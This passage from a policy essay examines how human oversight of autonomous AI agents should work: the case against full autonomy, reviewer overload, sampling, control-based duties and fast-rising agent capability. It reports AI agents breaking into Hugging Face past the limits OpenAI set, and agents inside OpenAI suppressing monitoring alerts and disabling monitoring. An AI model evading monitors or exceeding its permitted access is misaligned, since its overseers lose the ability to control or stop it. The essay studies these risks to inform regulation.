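Alexander's argument seems right for work that produces frequent, measurable results, and Utah's pilot shows that some regulators are willing to act on it. The argument is much less convincing for months-long projects and professional judgment, where evidence will accumulate slowly and the people assessing it often have something to lose.

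### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system should be allowed to write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints", which it calls full autonomy. The paper divides AI systems into five levels, from a model whose output doesn't affect what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code.

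They then consider how giving up human control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that autonomy can make an agent more helpful, but it also gives errors more chances to build up and lets the agent combine safe steps in unsafe ways. An agent that can write any code might get around the limits people have set. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and recommend semi-autonomous agents. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

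All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the next year. The break-in fits the paper's warning well, since the agents got past the limits OpenAI had set.

The best reply is that what the code can reach matters more than who writes it. Coding agents now write and run new code all day, so developers already use agents that fit the simple description of the top level, full autonomy. Most do little harm because they work on copies or have no access to payments and customer data. Automatic checks can also work better than human review, as in Anthropic's experiment, where a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Requiring a person's approval at every step could make an agent less safe if it led the company to neglect better checks.

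Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the classifier is another AI system and that someone still has to be able to overrule it. But they ask only that people keep some control, not that a person approve every step, and people do keep some control over an agent confined to a copy of the billing records. The disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests, at least for weak AI agents. It grows with more capable systems, because this argument depends on the limits holding.

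### One reviewer and weeks of work

People can fulfil a duty to review an agent's work only if they have time. If an employee receives two week-long pieces of agent work every day, and needs a day to review each properly, then after 20 working days the employee will have reviewed 20 pieces and have another 20 waiting. The employee could let the backlog grow, but is more likely to spend half a day on each piece and sign off on both. OpenAI's researchers may already be close to this point, given how many hours their agents run, though not all of that time produces something to review.

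The signature may then do little except determine who gets blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Article 14 would be much stronger with such a requirement. An employer could meet it by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers find.

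Sampling solves part of the problem. If an agent has sent 10,000 payment reminders, an employee can read 300 at random, and if all 300 are correct, probably fewer than 1% of the rest are wrong. Sampling doesn't work for a single merger report, because there is no larger set of reports to sample from.

A more realistic duty would make a named person responsible for the checks instead of for every result. Since 2002, US law has required the chief financial officers of public companies to certify that they have evaluated the company's financial controls, but they aren't expected to read every invoice. A head of billing could likewise answer for what agents may access, which changes need approval and how often someone tests the reviewers. Outside auditors also examine financial controls, but few companies have outside auditors for their agents. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House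 has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, but that deadline doesn't apply to the businesses that use their agents.

A duty to review all of an agent's output still makes sense for work that can't be sampled or tested, such as legal advice. It would limit the work a firm could give to agents to what its staff could review, and the firm would have to accept that limit or hire more reviewers.

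### When the agents improve

Some of these rules may start after the systems they were written for are out of date. If METR's reported time horizon of about 40 hours doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, it will be between 136 and 434 hours, or roughly one to three months of human work, when the EU's high-risk rules begin in December 2027. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on January 1, most of it would start in July 2028, when the same trends would give about 270 to 1,700 hours. The upper end is more than ten months of work. These horizons are the lengths of METR's tasks that agents would complete about half the time, and many offices will still be using older agents. The rules would therefore still have some use, but lawmakers can't assume that the most capable agents will still be weak.

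Rules that depend on a person reading the result will probably lose the most effectiveness over time. A manager can check that billing totals match without understanding how the agent moved the records, but few managers could judge a pricing strategy that took an agent the equivalent of a year of human work. Article 14 is more flexible because it requires oversight proportionate to a system's risks and autonomy. The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator change the required level of oversight without going back to Congress.

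Limits on access don't require anyone to understand the agent's work, so they should last longer. But a more capable agent may find a way around them, including by disabling the monitoring that people need to know when to stop it. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

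Permission granted after testing one agent may also carry over to another that hasn't been tested. If Utah's 250 reviewed prescription renewals came from one model and Doctronic then switched to a better one, the old results would be weaker evidence about the new model's mistakes. Requiring a new trial after every update would be safer, but it would discourage companies from switching to better models. A regulator could instead repeat the review only when an update changed how the agent behaved on a fixed set of test cases. That would work for prescriptions, but nobody yet has a comparable set of tests for projects that take a person months.
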